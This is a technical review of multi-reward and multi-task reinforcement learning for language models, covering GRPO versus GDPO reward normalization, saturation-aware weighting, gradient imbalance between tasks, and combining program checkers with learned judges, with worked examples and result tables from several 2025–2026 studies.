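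Whether rewarded work competes with other work for the same hours best distinguishes the cases with crowding out from those without it. A factory worker who inspects a clock twice finishes fewer clocks that hour. A Kenyan teacher can hold a preparation session on a Saturday without canceling a weekday lesson, and an Indian teacher who was doing little during school hours can teach more mathematics without teaching less science.

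This inference is weak because it rests on four studies that also differ in country, kind of work and size of reward, and none of them randomly varied how much spare time workers had. Dinerstein and Opper did not record how teachers spent their hours, so the competition for teachers' time in New York is an assumption. In China, spare capacity was not enough to protect quality. Workers on flat wages raised their output by about 21% after receiving only a letter, so they had room to work harder, yet the bonus still led them to take less care.

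Another possible explanation for part of the difference between Kenya and India is that each Kenyan teacher's own work had little effect on the chance of a prize, because the prizes went to whole schools. The Indian trial offers firmer evidence for this explanation, because a lottery also decided whether a bonus depended on one teacher or on the whole school. After two years, the gain in the rewarded subjects was 0.28 standard deviations with individual bonuses and 0.15 with group bonuses. After five years, the group bonuses had no statistically significant effect, even on the rewarded subjects. According to Muralidharan, the group schools' gains after the first year were mostly on repeated questions and multiple-choice questions, much as in Kenya.

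## Training on two checkable rewards when one is easier to earn

In the trials of performance pay, the neglected results earned no pay. When developers train a language model on two rewards at once, both goals count, and a program may score both reliably. Even so, one goal can improve long before the other. Liu, Dong and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA studied this problem in *GDPO* (2026), using pairs of rewards such as one for a correct answer and one for a short answer.

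### Adding first or normalizing first

GRPO with several rewards usually adds up each answer's rewards and then normalizes the totals. Suppose the model writes two answers to a problem, and each can earn 1 for being correct and 1 for being short. If the first answer earns nothing and the second earns 1, the mean is 0.5 and the sample standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second answer earns both rewards instead, the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71. The second answer is therefore reinforced no more strongly for meeting both goals than for meeting one.

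Liu and colleagues' method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), first normalizes each reward separately within the group, then adds the results. An answer that scores higher than the other on both goals now gets an advantage of 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41, while one that scores higher on a single goal gets 0.71. A last step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of problems so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed normalizing each reward separately, without that last step.

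The change also affects which answers in a group get the most credit. In the next example, the model writes four answers to one problem.

| Answer | Correct | Short | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under GDPO, before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but long | 1 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.63 |
| Wrong but short (two answers) | 0 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

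GRPO scores a correct long answer the same as a wrong short one, because both receive a total reward of 1. GDPO compares each reward with its own average. It favours the correct answer here because only one answer in four was correct, so the reward for correctness is further above its average than the more common reward for being short.

Separate normalization does not always help. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of three answers earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. All the totals are 1, so GRPO produces no update. GDPO produces none either, contrary to what they state, because each answer's two normalized rewards are equal and opposite and cancel when added.

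### Short answers and correct answers

Liu and colleagues trained three models on about 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems for 500 steps. The models were DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-7B, which are small relatives of DeepSeek's R1, and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They have roughly 1.5, 7 and 4 billion parameters, so all three are far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

The correctness reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. The length reward was 1 if the response had at most 4,000 *tokens* (the words and word fragments that a model produces one at a time). Both rewards had the same range and weight.

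With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, and correctness dipped as the length reward rose. Correctness then recovered under both, but more under GDPO. Under GRPO, it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

The table shows results on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Before training, each of the three models exceeded the length limit more often on this test set than on the other four. Each cell gives accuracy, followed by the share of responses over 4,000 tokens.

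| Model | Before training | After GRPO | After GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

AIME accuracy ended lower than it began in all six runs, although in one it fell by only 0.4 percentage points. The differences between the algorithms are less certain, because the exam has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, and Liu and colleagues give only one result for each model and algorithm.

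Accuracy held up better on the other test sets. DeepSeek-R1-7B's average accuracy across all five rose from 68.0% to 68.3% with GRPO and 68.8% with GDPO, while the share of overlong responses fell from 54.2% to below 1%. The model had apparently been writing more than it needed for most problems. Accuracy fell where it had used the extra length most often.

A run trained on correctness alone would help show whether the length reward explains those losses, but the study doesn't include one. Training also cut off every response at 8,000 tokens, whereas the tests allowed 32,000. A response cut off before its final answer gets no correctness reward, so that reward alone would also have pushed the models toward shorter reasoning. If hard problems need long reasoning, then correctness and brevity partly conflict, and no way of combining the rewards could remove that part of the conflict.

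*Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and tested the models earlier in training. After 50 steps, DeepSeek-R1-7B's average accuracy had fallen from 64.7% to 58.3% with GRPO and to 57.5% with GDPO. GRPO was also slightly ahead on the other two models. If GDPO protects correctness better, the benefit comes later in training.

### Changing the weight and changing the reward

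A developer who cares more about correct answers than about length would lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tried this on DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Halving the length weight changed the share of overlong AIME responses by only 0.2 percentage points under GRPO and 0.6 under GDPO. At a weight of 0.25, the share rose more, but only to 4.9% under GRPO and 3.9% under GDPO, compared with 85.6% before training.

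GRPO's normalization is part of the reason that lowering the length weight can have little effect. Suppose the model gets a problem wrong in every answer, so that the rewards differ only because of length. Halving the length weight halves each total reward's distance from the group mean, but it also halves the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, so the advantages don't change. The weight can affect the advantages only in groups where correctness also varies.

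Under GDPO, the weight multiplies the advantages after normalization, so it doesn't cancel in this way. A likely explanation is that a smaller weight slows the rise in the length reward without changing its final value. If the length reward reaches its maximum in about 100 steps at full weight, 500 steps leave plenty of time to reach it at a smaller weight.

The length weight had more effect on accuracy. Under GRPO, AIME accuracy rose with each reduction in that weight, from 50.2% at a weight of 1 to 53.3% at 0.25. These are small differences between single runs, but all are in the direction a developer would want.

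Liu and colleagues then changed the reward itself so that a response earned the length reward only if it was also correct. With both weights at 1, a correct short response earns 2, a correct long one earns 1, and a wrong one earns 0 whatever its length. The model can no longer earn reward by giving up sooner on a problem it can't solve.

The table compares the two designs under GDPO, again with AIME accuracy first and the share of overlong responses second.

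| Weight on length | Reward for any short response | Reward only for short, correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 53.1%, 0.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.4%, 1.5% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.50 | 53.8%, 0.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 54.7%, 3.9% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

At equal weights, the conditional reward raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% the model scored before training. Responses were still far shorter than before training. A wrong answer now forfeits both rewards, so correctness also counts for more. The added weight alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since giving correctness four times the weight of the ordinary length reward had raised accuracy only to 54.7%.

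Liu and colleagues also find that the weights work more predictably once the reward is conditional. Their results support this better for GRPO than for GDPO. Under GRPO, the share of overlong AIME responses rose from 29.2% to 38.3%, 43.8% and 51.2% as the weight was reduced. Under GDPO, nearly all the change came with the first reduction.

In their coding experiment, they trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to pass test cases and keep correct programs short, with and without another easily checked reward for programs that run without errors. Under GDPO, the added reward reduced errors on all four test sets, from 13.2% of programs to 2.5% on one of them. The share of test cases passed was 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points lower, which is mild crowding out. Under GRPO, however, the added reward raised that share on three of the four sets.

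### Two rules with equal rewards

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of ease more cleanly. The small model Qwen3-1.7B was given ordinary prompts with two added rules, such as starting the response with a verb. A program checked both rules and gave a reward of 0.5 for each one followed. If the model followed one rule much more often than the other before training, it could end up learning only the easier rule, whereas if it followed both about equally often, it tended to learn both.

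Their theory explains why. In a simplified model, the score that determines a response's probability grows at a rate equal to

probability of the response × its advantage

where the advantage here is just the reward minus the average reward. Suppose 30% of responses follow only the easy rule and earn 0.5, 1% follow both and earn 1, and the rest earn nothing. Treating each kind as a single response, the average reward is 0.16. The half-right response grows at 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102, and the fully right one at 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.008. Although the fully right response has the larger advantage, the half-right one grows about twelve times as fast because the model produces it so much more often. As it takes over, the average reward rises toward 0.5 and the fully right response becomes rarer still. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stay stuck at this point for an arbitrarily long time.

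They suggest rewarding only responses that follow both rules. In the example, the response that follows only one rule then earns less than the average reward and starts to become less likely. In their experiments, this sometimes taught the model both rules when separate rewards had taught it only one.

The remedy can also fail. Shang and colleagues report cases in which the model learned both rules quickly when each was rewarded separately but learned nothing when it was rewarded only for following both. A model that almost never follows both rules almost never earns the combined reward, much like the small model that never learned the film quotation in Clay and colleagues' experiments. The same cases show that a rule's starting success rate does not fully determine how easy it is to learn.

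### When the simple check came last

In the mathematics experiment, the goal that sounds simpler improved first. Liu and colleagues found the reverse when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call tools by writing structured requests to other programs. The format reward was 1 if the response contained the required sections in the right order and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, with partial credit for the right tool, parameter names and values.

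They also tested GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, a change OLMo 3's developers made. The table gives averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use.

| Training | Accuracy of tool calls | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

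Without the division, the model became much better at choosing tools but entirely stopped following a format that a few lines of code can check. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability in training. A more specific cause may be that the correctness reward could vary by 6 points and the format reward by only 1.

The table shows the largest positive advantage in each of two example groups of four responses. In the first group, all four responses are equally correct and one has the right format. In the second, none has the right format, two score 3 for correctness and two score −3.

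| What varies in the group | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Correctness | 0.87 | 3.00 |

With the division, a difference in format can push the model as strongly as a difference in correctness, at least in groups where correctness doesn't vary. Without it, the push for correctness is four times as strong. Once the model stops producing the format altogether, the format reward has no effect on training.

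When two rewards both vary within a group, the one with the larger standard deviation still has more influence on the advantage after GRPO normalizes by division. Ichihara and colleagues show that if the rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. In a worked example from *CorrGRPO* (2026) with three rewards, the one with by far the largest scale accounts for about 91% of the variance GRPO uses to normalize.

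Scale is only part of the explanation. GDPO removes differences in scale, yet Zheng and colleagues still found that models learned to call tools accurately before they learned the format. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same order and describes the all-or-nothing format reward as harder to learn.

Zheng and colleagues trace this to how often a reward gives the model anything to compare. If a response earns an all-or-nothing reward with probability p, a group of G responses contains both successes and failures with probability

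1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

At a success rate of 5%, close to the model's starting rate for format, only 19% of groups of four responses are mixed, meaning they contain both successes and failures. At 35%, about the rate at which DeepSeek-R1-1.5B met the length limit before training in Zheng and colleagues' tests, 81% are mixed. GDPO gives every mixed group the same total influence, measured by its squared advantages, so a reward earned 35% of the time would have over four times as much influence on the whole batch as one earned 5% of the time. The graded correctness reward also benefits because two wrong tool calls can earn different scores.

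Whether the easy reward always wins depends on what "easy" means. If "easy" means simple to describe or check, the tool-calling results contradict the claim. If it means that the model's responses at the start of training often earn different rewards, the claim fits both experiments much better. Developers can estimate this before training by sampling some responses. If they call a reward easy because it rose first, the claim is true by definition and can't be used to make predictions.

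### Giving less weight to a nearly perfect reward

After a reward has nearly reached its maximum, it can still influence training whenever one response in a group fails to earn it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, therefore reduce a reward's weight as it approaches saturation. Their method, SA-MRPO, normalizes each reward separately, as GDPO does, and then multiplies it by

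effective weight = chosen weight × (1 − s)^γ

Here s is the reward's average over the current batch, rescaled so that the reward's minimum is 0 and its maximum is 1. The developer sets γ, which controls how sharply the weight falls. At γ = 0 the method is the same as GDPO.

Suppose 95% of responses are short enough and 40% are correct, and both chosen weights are 1. With γ = 0.75, the effective weight is 0.05^0.75 = 0.11 for length and 0.60^0.75 = 0.68 for correctness. In a group with three short, wrong responses and one long, correct response, the two rewards cancel under GDPO, as in the three-answer example above, and the model learns nothing from the group. Under SA-MRPO, before the final rescaling, the correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 × (0.68 − 0.11), or about +1.0, and each wrong one gets about −0.33.

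Wang, Chen and colleagues first compared the methods on five mathematics test sets, using three combinations of model and rewards. SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of the 15 comparisons, though it produced more overlong responses in 10 of them. The share of overlong responses never exceeded 1.7%.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter relative of R1 with a stricter length reward, which began to fall at 1,024 tokens and reached zero at 2,048. The table gives averages over two or three training runs, except in the first row.

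| Training | Correctness reward | Length reward | Accuracy on four test sets | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.327 | 0.419 | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 0.448 | 0.997 | 42.6% | 487 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 0.533 | 0.923 | 49.9% | 856 |

GDPO brought the length reward almost to its maximum, but average accuracy on the outside test sets fell by about 5 points. SA-MRPO earned less of the length reward and avoided that fall. Its accuracy was not clearly higher than before training, and on AIME it scored 28.3%, far below the original 50.0%. SA-MRPO's longer responses probably explain some of its lead over GDPO, but they may not explain all of it, because another weighting method, SAW, produced responses of almost exactly the same average length and had a lower average accuracy of 47.4%.

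Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge several limits:

- Nothing in the method protects a goal that the model has already mastered. If the goals conflict, the reduced weight can let it get worse.
- The distance to the maximum may not be real room for improvement. If 40% of the problems are beyond the model, the correctness reward can never rise above 0.6, but the formula will keep treating the rest as achievable.
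- Errors in a reward can mislead the formula. In one test, the researchers set about 30% of the length rewards to zero at random, which made length look less saturated than it was. Correctness fell by 2.1 points with SA-MRPO at γ = 0.75, compared with 5.9 points with GDPO.
- Many of the comparisons, including the 15 above, use a single training run for each setting.

Zheng and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite for a saturated reward. Mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures, are as rare at a 95% success rate as at 5%. Their method gives extra weight to any reward with few mixed groups, in proportion to the square root of the shortfall. On DeepSeek-R1-7B, its two versions brought 99% of training responses under the length limit after 50 and 56 steps, compared with 142 for GDPO. The faster version was less accurate than GDPO on two of the three models after 50 steps.

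A developer has reason to strengthen the last few corrections if other software depends on nearly every response obeying a rule, but would do better to weaken them if short answers are only a convenience. The developer can't tell which case applies from the success rate or the number of mixed groups.

Other researchers change where each reward acts instead of how much it counts. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) trains one variant of a model for each reward and another that captures failures on any of them, then combines their predictions as the model writes. When format and length rewards were added to tool-calling training, correctness clearly dropped under GDPO but hardly changed under this method. Zhai and colleagues direct each reward mainly to the parts of a response that affect its score. After 10 steps, their model used the required format in 97%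 of test cases, compared with 2% under GDPO. Their method can't target a length reward this way, because length doesn't depend on any particular part of a response.

Programs scored every reward in these mathematics, coding and tool-calling experiments, so differences in measurability can't explain why one goal moved ahead of the other. Differences in the rewards' scale and how easy they were to improve were enough to make one goal lag and, in some runs, get worse. To show that noisy scoring also holds back a goal such as clear prose, researchers would have to compare rewards with similar scales and starting success rates, or use a more accurate judge while changing nothing else.

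## Training on several checkable tasks with unequal gradients

In the experiments on correctness and length, each answer received two rewards. Developers also train one model on several tasks at once, such as programming and mathematics, and score each answer only on its own task. The tasks still share the model's parameters, so one task can influence training far more than the others even if the developer samples them all equally.

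### How one task can dominate an average

A task's gradient points in the direction of parameter change that raises the task's reward fastest, and its length, or *norm*, is the rate of that increase. A small step along the gradient raises the reward by roughly the step size times the squared norm.

When a batch of prompts mixes several tasks, the update follows the average of their gradients. Suppose three tasks have gradients at right angles, with norms of √33 (about 5.7), 1 and 1. The first task accounts for 33/35, or 94%, of the squared length of the average, and a small step improves it 33 times as fast as either of the others.

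The average still contains a third of each small gradient, so the large gradient does harm only when something limits the step size, as in the earlier example of correctness and clarity. A developer may have to lower the *learning rate*, the multiplier that sets how far each update moves the parameters, to keep the first task stable. Adam, a widely used optimizer, has a similar effect because it shrinks the steps of parameters whose recent gradients were large. The two tasks with small gradients then improve more slowly than they would without the first task.

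### Code, arithmetic and harder mathematics

In work done at Meta, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, measured how unequal the gradients are in practice. They trained three small models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, with GRPO on two mixtures of tasks:

- programming-contest code, Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target), MATH and FinQA (questions about financial tables and text), for 300 steps;
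- basic arithmetic, MATH and the harder mathematics set DeepScaleR, for 100 steps.

A program gave each answer a score of 1 if it was correct, 0.1 if only the format was right, and 0 otherwise. Each task was equally likely to supply a prompt, regardless of the size of its dataset.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the squared gradient norm for code was up to 15 times that for MATH, so the norm itself was up to about 3.9 times as large. In the other mixture, the squared norm for arithmetic was up to 33 times those for the harder mathematics, or about 5.7 times without squaring. Wu and colleagues compare this to giving arithmetic a learning rate 5.7 times as high as the other tasks'.

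To save computation, the researchers measured gradients only in the model's last attention block. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 of these blocks, and in that model they also checked the first and middle ones, where the tasks ranked in much the same order.

They also removed sampling noise from the estimate. A gradient computed from a few answers is the true gradient plus a random error, which adds to the gradient's squared length. So they split each batch in half and took the dot product of the two halves' gradients, in which independent errors cancel on average.

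This compares the true gradients fairly, but the update uses the noisy ones. If two tasks have true squared norms of 33 and 1 and the noise adds 100 to each, the noisy gradients have squared norms of 133 and 101. The ratio of 33 therefore describes the systematic part of each task's contribution to the update, and may overstate the difference in how far each task moves the parameters in a single step.

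### Large gradients did not mean more to learn

A larger gradient could be useful if it came from the task with the most room to improve. To test this, Wu and colleagues measured *learning gain*, which is the average training reward over a window of steps after a given point in training minus the average over the same number of steps before it. They calculated it at three points, using windows of 75 steps for the first mixture and 25 for the second.

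Code had the largest gradients in its mixture on Qwen2.5-7B but some of the smallest gains. Arithmetic had the smallest gains in the second half of training, when its gradients were still the largest.

Their theoretical explanation is that tasks differ in curvature. For a simple quadratic objective,

squared gradient norm = 2 × curvature × distance from the best reward

Two tasks equally far from their best reward can therefore have squared gradient norms that differ by a factor of 33 if their curvatures differ by the same factor. Within one task, the gradient shrinks as the reward approaches its maximum, which matches what Wu and colleagues observed.

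The same measurements are evidence against the idea that training simply neglects tasks with smaller gradients. If large gradients had kept the other tasks from learning, those tasks should have improved little, yet several improved more than code did. They might have improved still more with equal gradients, but testing that requires a comparison run.

Wu and colleagues tested the opposite approach, choosing tasks with larger gradients more often. In this method, which they call gradient-proportional sampling, a task's chance of selection rose exponentially with its gradient norm, with a minimum of 10%. At their main setting, before the minimum was applied, a task whose gradient norm was 0.02 larger than another's was about seven times as likely to be chosen. The table gives average test accuracy.

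| Model | Four tasks: equal sampling | Four tasks: by gradient | Mathematics: equal sampling | Mathematics: by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 50.5% | 63.3% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0% | 60.5% | 69.7% | 66.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.6% | 46.1% | 55.6% | 55.2% |

The average fell in five of the six comparisons, but most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. In a separate check, a milder setting produced nearly equal sampling, and Llama-3.2-3B still scored 43.7% on the four tasks, 2.9 points below the run with equal sampling. The drop in Countdown is harder to attribute to chance because it occurred on all three models, by between 2 and 7.5 points. Extra prompts for other tasks probably displaced Countdown practice.

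### Explanations that failed

Each answer's contribution to the gradient is its advantage multiplied by the gradient of its log-probability, which describes how the parameters affect the chance of producing that answer. Wu and colleagues found that larger advantages went with larger gradients within each task, but not between tasks. At the same average size of advantage, MATH had much smaller gradients than FinQA.

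Reward level and text length didn't explain the differences either. Gradients shrank within each task as its reward rose, but tasks with high rewards didn't have consistently larger or smaller gradients than tasks with low rewards. FinQA had the longest prompts, averaging 1,162 tokens, and large gradients, but arithmetic had the shortest prompts, averaging 105 tokens, and the largest gradients in its mixture.

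The remaining possible causes of the imbalance are the log-probability gradients and how far those of different answers reinforce or cancel one another. Wu and colleagues attribute the imbalance to inherent differences between tasks, but did not separate these two possibilities. Gradient size in effect weights the tasks in a way no developer chose. This weighting doesn't simply favour the easiest task, since code dominated one mixture and arithmetic the other.

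The version published in 2026 still doesn't try to correct the imbalance, and Wu and colleagues write in the limitations section that "we only report these observations". They never rescaled the gradients to equal norms to see whether a lagging task recovered, and they report no single-task runs, which could reveal whether the tasks crowd each other out. Every task was checkable, so the study can't show whether a judged objective would have a smaller gradient.

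### Rebalancing the prompts that still teach something

In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing a remedy, although they correct a different imbalance. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, Zebra logic puzzles and ARC, in which the model infers a rule from examples. A prompt is uninformative when all the answers to it score the same. Such prompts were much more common in ARC than in Zebra, so sampling the tasks equally gave ARC less than an equal share of the useful prompts.

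With standard GRPO, accuracy on the weakest task was 30.3%. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that replaces uninformative prompts with newly drawn ones, raised it to 52.6%. Ramesh and colleagues raised it further, to 58.8%, by giving more weight to tasks that scored low or improved slowly and by resampling until each task had its intended share of the informative prompts.

Changing the task weights without equalizing each task's share of informative prompts worked poorly. ARC was assigned an average of about 80% of the batch but supplied only about 45% of the informative prompts. Accuracy on the weakest task rose to 41.9%, but the average over all three tasks fell from 52.0% to 43.9%. Equalizing the shares, with no change in weights, raised accuracy on the weakest task to 54.6% and the average to 68.9%.

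The extra computation that resampling takes doesn't explain the improvement. After 80 hours of training, the weakest task was at 34.5% with GRPO, 43.2% with DAPO and 53.6% with one setting of the full method. On a larger model and a mixture of MATH, ARC and science questions, the final figures were 15.0%, 25.0% and 37.6%.

So a checkable task can lag badly for reasons a developer can fix without changing how the task is measured. It is less clear whether the other tasks crowded out the one that lagged, because Ramesh and colleagues don't compare their model with one trained on that task alone for the same time. Uninformative prompts also can't explain the arithmetic result at Meta. The models there ended training with at least 95% of arithmetic problems correct, so many prompts late in training must have produced only correct answers, yet arithmetic still had the largest gradient.

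### Domains that improved one another

In *To Mix or To Merge*, Wang, Long and Tang (2026) compare joint training with training on each domain separately. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14 million examples. Starting from that fine-tuned model, they trained four specialist models for 200 steps each, one for each domain (mathematics, coding, science and instruction following), and a joint model for 400 steps on all four. Programs supplied the rewards. The joint model was trained about half as much on each domain as the specialist was.

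| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Specialist in that domain | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 54.9 | 71.5 | 73.9 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 51.3 | 63.5 | 64.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (coding) | 51.3 | 59.4 | 59.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 53.4 | 55.4 | 56.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (science) | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 46.1 | 56.2 | 53.7 |
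| IFEval (instruction following) | 79.5 | 88.2 | 90.3 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 38.4 | 56.1 | 55.8 |

The joint model matched or beat the specialist on six of the eight tests. Many of the differences are small, but even a tie is notable because the joint model had half as much practice. The specialists also improved outside their own domains in 23 of 24 comparisons. Training on mathematics alone raised the GPQA-Diamond score to 56.8, slightly above the science specialist's. Training on instruction following alone raised the AIME 2025 score by 10 points. This surprising gain may come from a general improvement, such as finishing answers more reliably, rather than better mathematics.

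The joint run used a third of the computing time of the four specialist runs combined. A later version of the paper adds a fifth domain, using software tools. It compares 1,000 steps of joint training with five specialists trained for 200 steps each and then merged into one model. The joint model averaged 61.2 over nine tests, compared with 57.0 for the merged model.

A good average score can hide interference between tasks. The later version compares the joint model with the mathematics specialist on each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, using 64 attempts per problem. According to its table, joint training helped on 12 problems, hurt on 9 and made no difference on 9, although the paper's text gives different counts. The success rate rose from 5% to 55% on one problem and fell from 81% to 58% on another. The gains on just four problems add up to more than the net gain across all 30.

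The clearest loss was in a skill that earned no reward. Wang, Long and Tang asked each model to judge whether its own reasoning, shown without the final answer, was good enough to support a correct answer. Average accuracy was 83.3% before reinforcement learning, between 77.0% and 91.1% for the five specialists, and 58.1% for the joint model. They see the joint model's drop as a sign of interference between domains. But the joint model trained for 1,000 steps and each specialist for 400, so longer training could be responsible. Formatting may also explain part of the drop, because a response with no readable verdict counted as judging the reasoning insufficient.

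### Size and direction

Unequal gradients and cooperation between tasks are compatible, because the norm of a gradient says nothing about its direction. Suppose one task has a gradient norm of 5.7 and another a norm of 1, and an update follows their sum. Relative to an update on the second task alone, that task's progress is

1 + 5.7 × cosine of the angle between the gradients

The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.

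| Cosine | Progress of the task with the small gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.57 | Spillover |
| 0 | 1.00 | No effect |
| −0.1 | 0.43 | Crowding out |
| −0.2 | −0.14 | Absolute decline |

A large gradient therefore magnifies whatever effect one task has on another, good or bad. Wu and colleagues report gradient norms but not the angles between tasks' gradients. Wang, Long and Tang don't report the norms for each domain, so their gradients may have been just as unequal as those Wu and colleagues measured. They did compare the total parameter changes from training in each domain, and found that these pointed in somewhat similar directions, most of all among mathematics, coding and science. This fits the top row of the table.

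The tasks and starting model could also explain some of the difference. *To Mix or To Merge* included no domain as easy as basic arithmetic, and it acknowledges that extensive fine-tuning of the starting model may have made transfer between domains easier.

Two tasks' gradients can conflict in parts of a model even when their overall cosine is near zero. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) reports that gradients for mathematics and question answering were almost at right angles over the whole model, but consistently conflicted in some components and consistently cooperated in others. Training on one domain doesn't generally help another, either. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) cites several studies in which it hurt performance in another domain or the outcome depended on the mix and order of the data. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang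 and colleagues (2026) found that gradients often conflicted when they mixed mathematics with open-ended chat, but a reward model scored the chat, so the tasks were not all checkable.

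## Training with a checker and a judge together

To test directly whether training favours measurable goals, researchers need runs in which a program scores one goal and a judge scores another. Both can score the same answer, for example when a story has to be good and also under 500 words. Or the run can mix prompts, with the program scoring mathematics and the judge scoring chat.

### How much the judge counts

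Suppose GRPO adds a pass/fail reward to a judge's score for the same answer. If half the answers pass, the pass/fail reward has a standard deviation of 0.5. The judge can give anything from 0 to 1, but its scores bunch together, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the two are independent, their variances add up, and the judge supplies

0.05² / (0.5² + 0.05²) = 0.0025 / 0.2525 ≈ 1%

of the variance of the sum. Both rewards have the same range and the same written weight, yet the judge hardly affects which answers training reinforces.

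A judge with almost no influence early in training can determine most of the updates later, even if the reward weights stay the same. When the pass rate is 50%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers contain only passes or only failures. At 95%, about two-thirds of the groups contain only passes. In those groups only the judge's scores vary, and GRPO rescales them to a standard deviation of one, however small their differences are.

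This problem doesn't arise when the program and the judge score different prompts, because GRPO normalizes the scores for each prompt separately. When both score the same answer, normalizing each reward separately, as GDPO does, gives them equal weight.

Neither approach makes the judge more accurate. If three quarters of the variance in its scores is error, the scores correlate only 0.5 with true quality, so real differences in quality count half as much as they should. The developers could compensate by doubling the judge's weight, but that would raise error from 37.5% to 60% of the variance in the combined score. Random errors tend to cancel over many prompts, but consistent errors, such as a preference for long answers, do not.

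### Low variance and wrong scores

A reward model can rank answers perfectly and still teach slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as

1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

where the variance is measured over the model's own answers at the start of training. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's scores. A judge with a hundredth of the checker's variance, as in the example above, has a minimum time about 4.6 times as long.

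In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used a strong reward model as a stand-in for human preferences, so they knew the "true" reward of every answer. They trained five weaker reward models, which ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's answers correctly. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. It ranked every pair correctly, but its scores had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. Language models trained with the sixth improved more slowly in true reward than models trained with less accurate ones.

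Across these reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Accuracy matters more in longer training, when the language model can start to exploit the reward model's errors.

These runs used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. GRPO does, and when the judge is the only reward, this division cancels out any uniform shrinking of the judge's scores. It can't do so when those scores are added to a checker's much larger reward, so low variance is most likely to hold back a judged goal when it is trained alongside a checkable one.

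Errors in the judge's verdicts may matter less than one would expect. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* trained small Qwen3 models to answer medical, legal and financial questions, using different language models as judges. It measured each judge's agreement with three frontier models by F1 score, where 1 is perfect agreement. On average, models trained with the inexpensive judge Gemma 4 26B scored within one point, on a 100-point scale, of those trained with the best judge in each setting.

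A judge's F1 score, which measures agreement, was a poor guide to how well it would work in training. On hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B had an F1 score of 0.76 and produced one of the better models. Qwen3 8B scored about the same when judging its own answers, but produced a model worse than the untrained one. A very weak judge, with an F1 score of 0.54, still improved the 8-billion-parameter model slightly but made the 1.7-billion-parameter model much worse. F1 counts right and wrong verdicts, whereas GRPO depends on whether the judge ranks the answers to one prompt correctly. These runs show that training can tolerate errors in judging, but they included no competing checkable reward, so they don't show that training would still improve a noisily judged goal when a precisely measured one competes with it.

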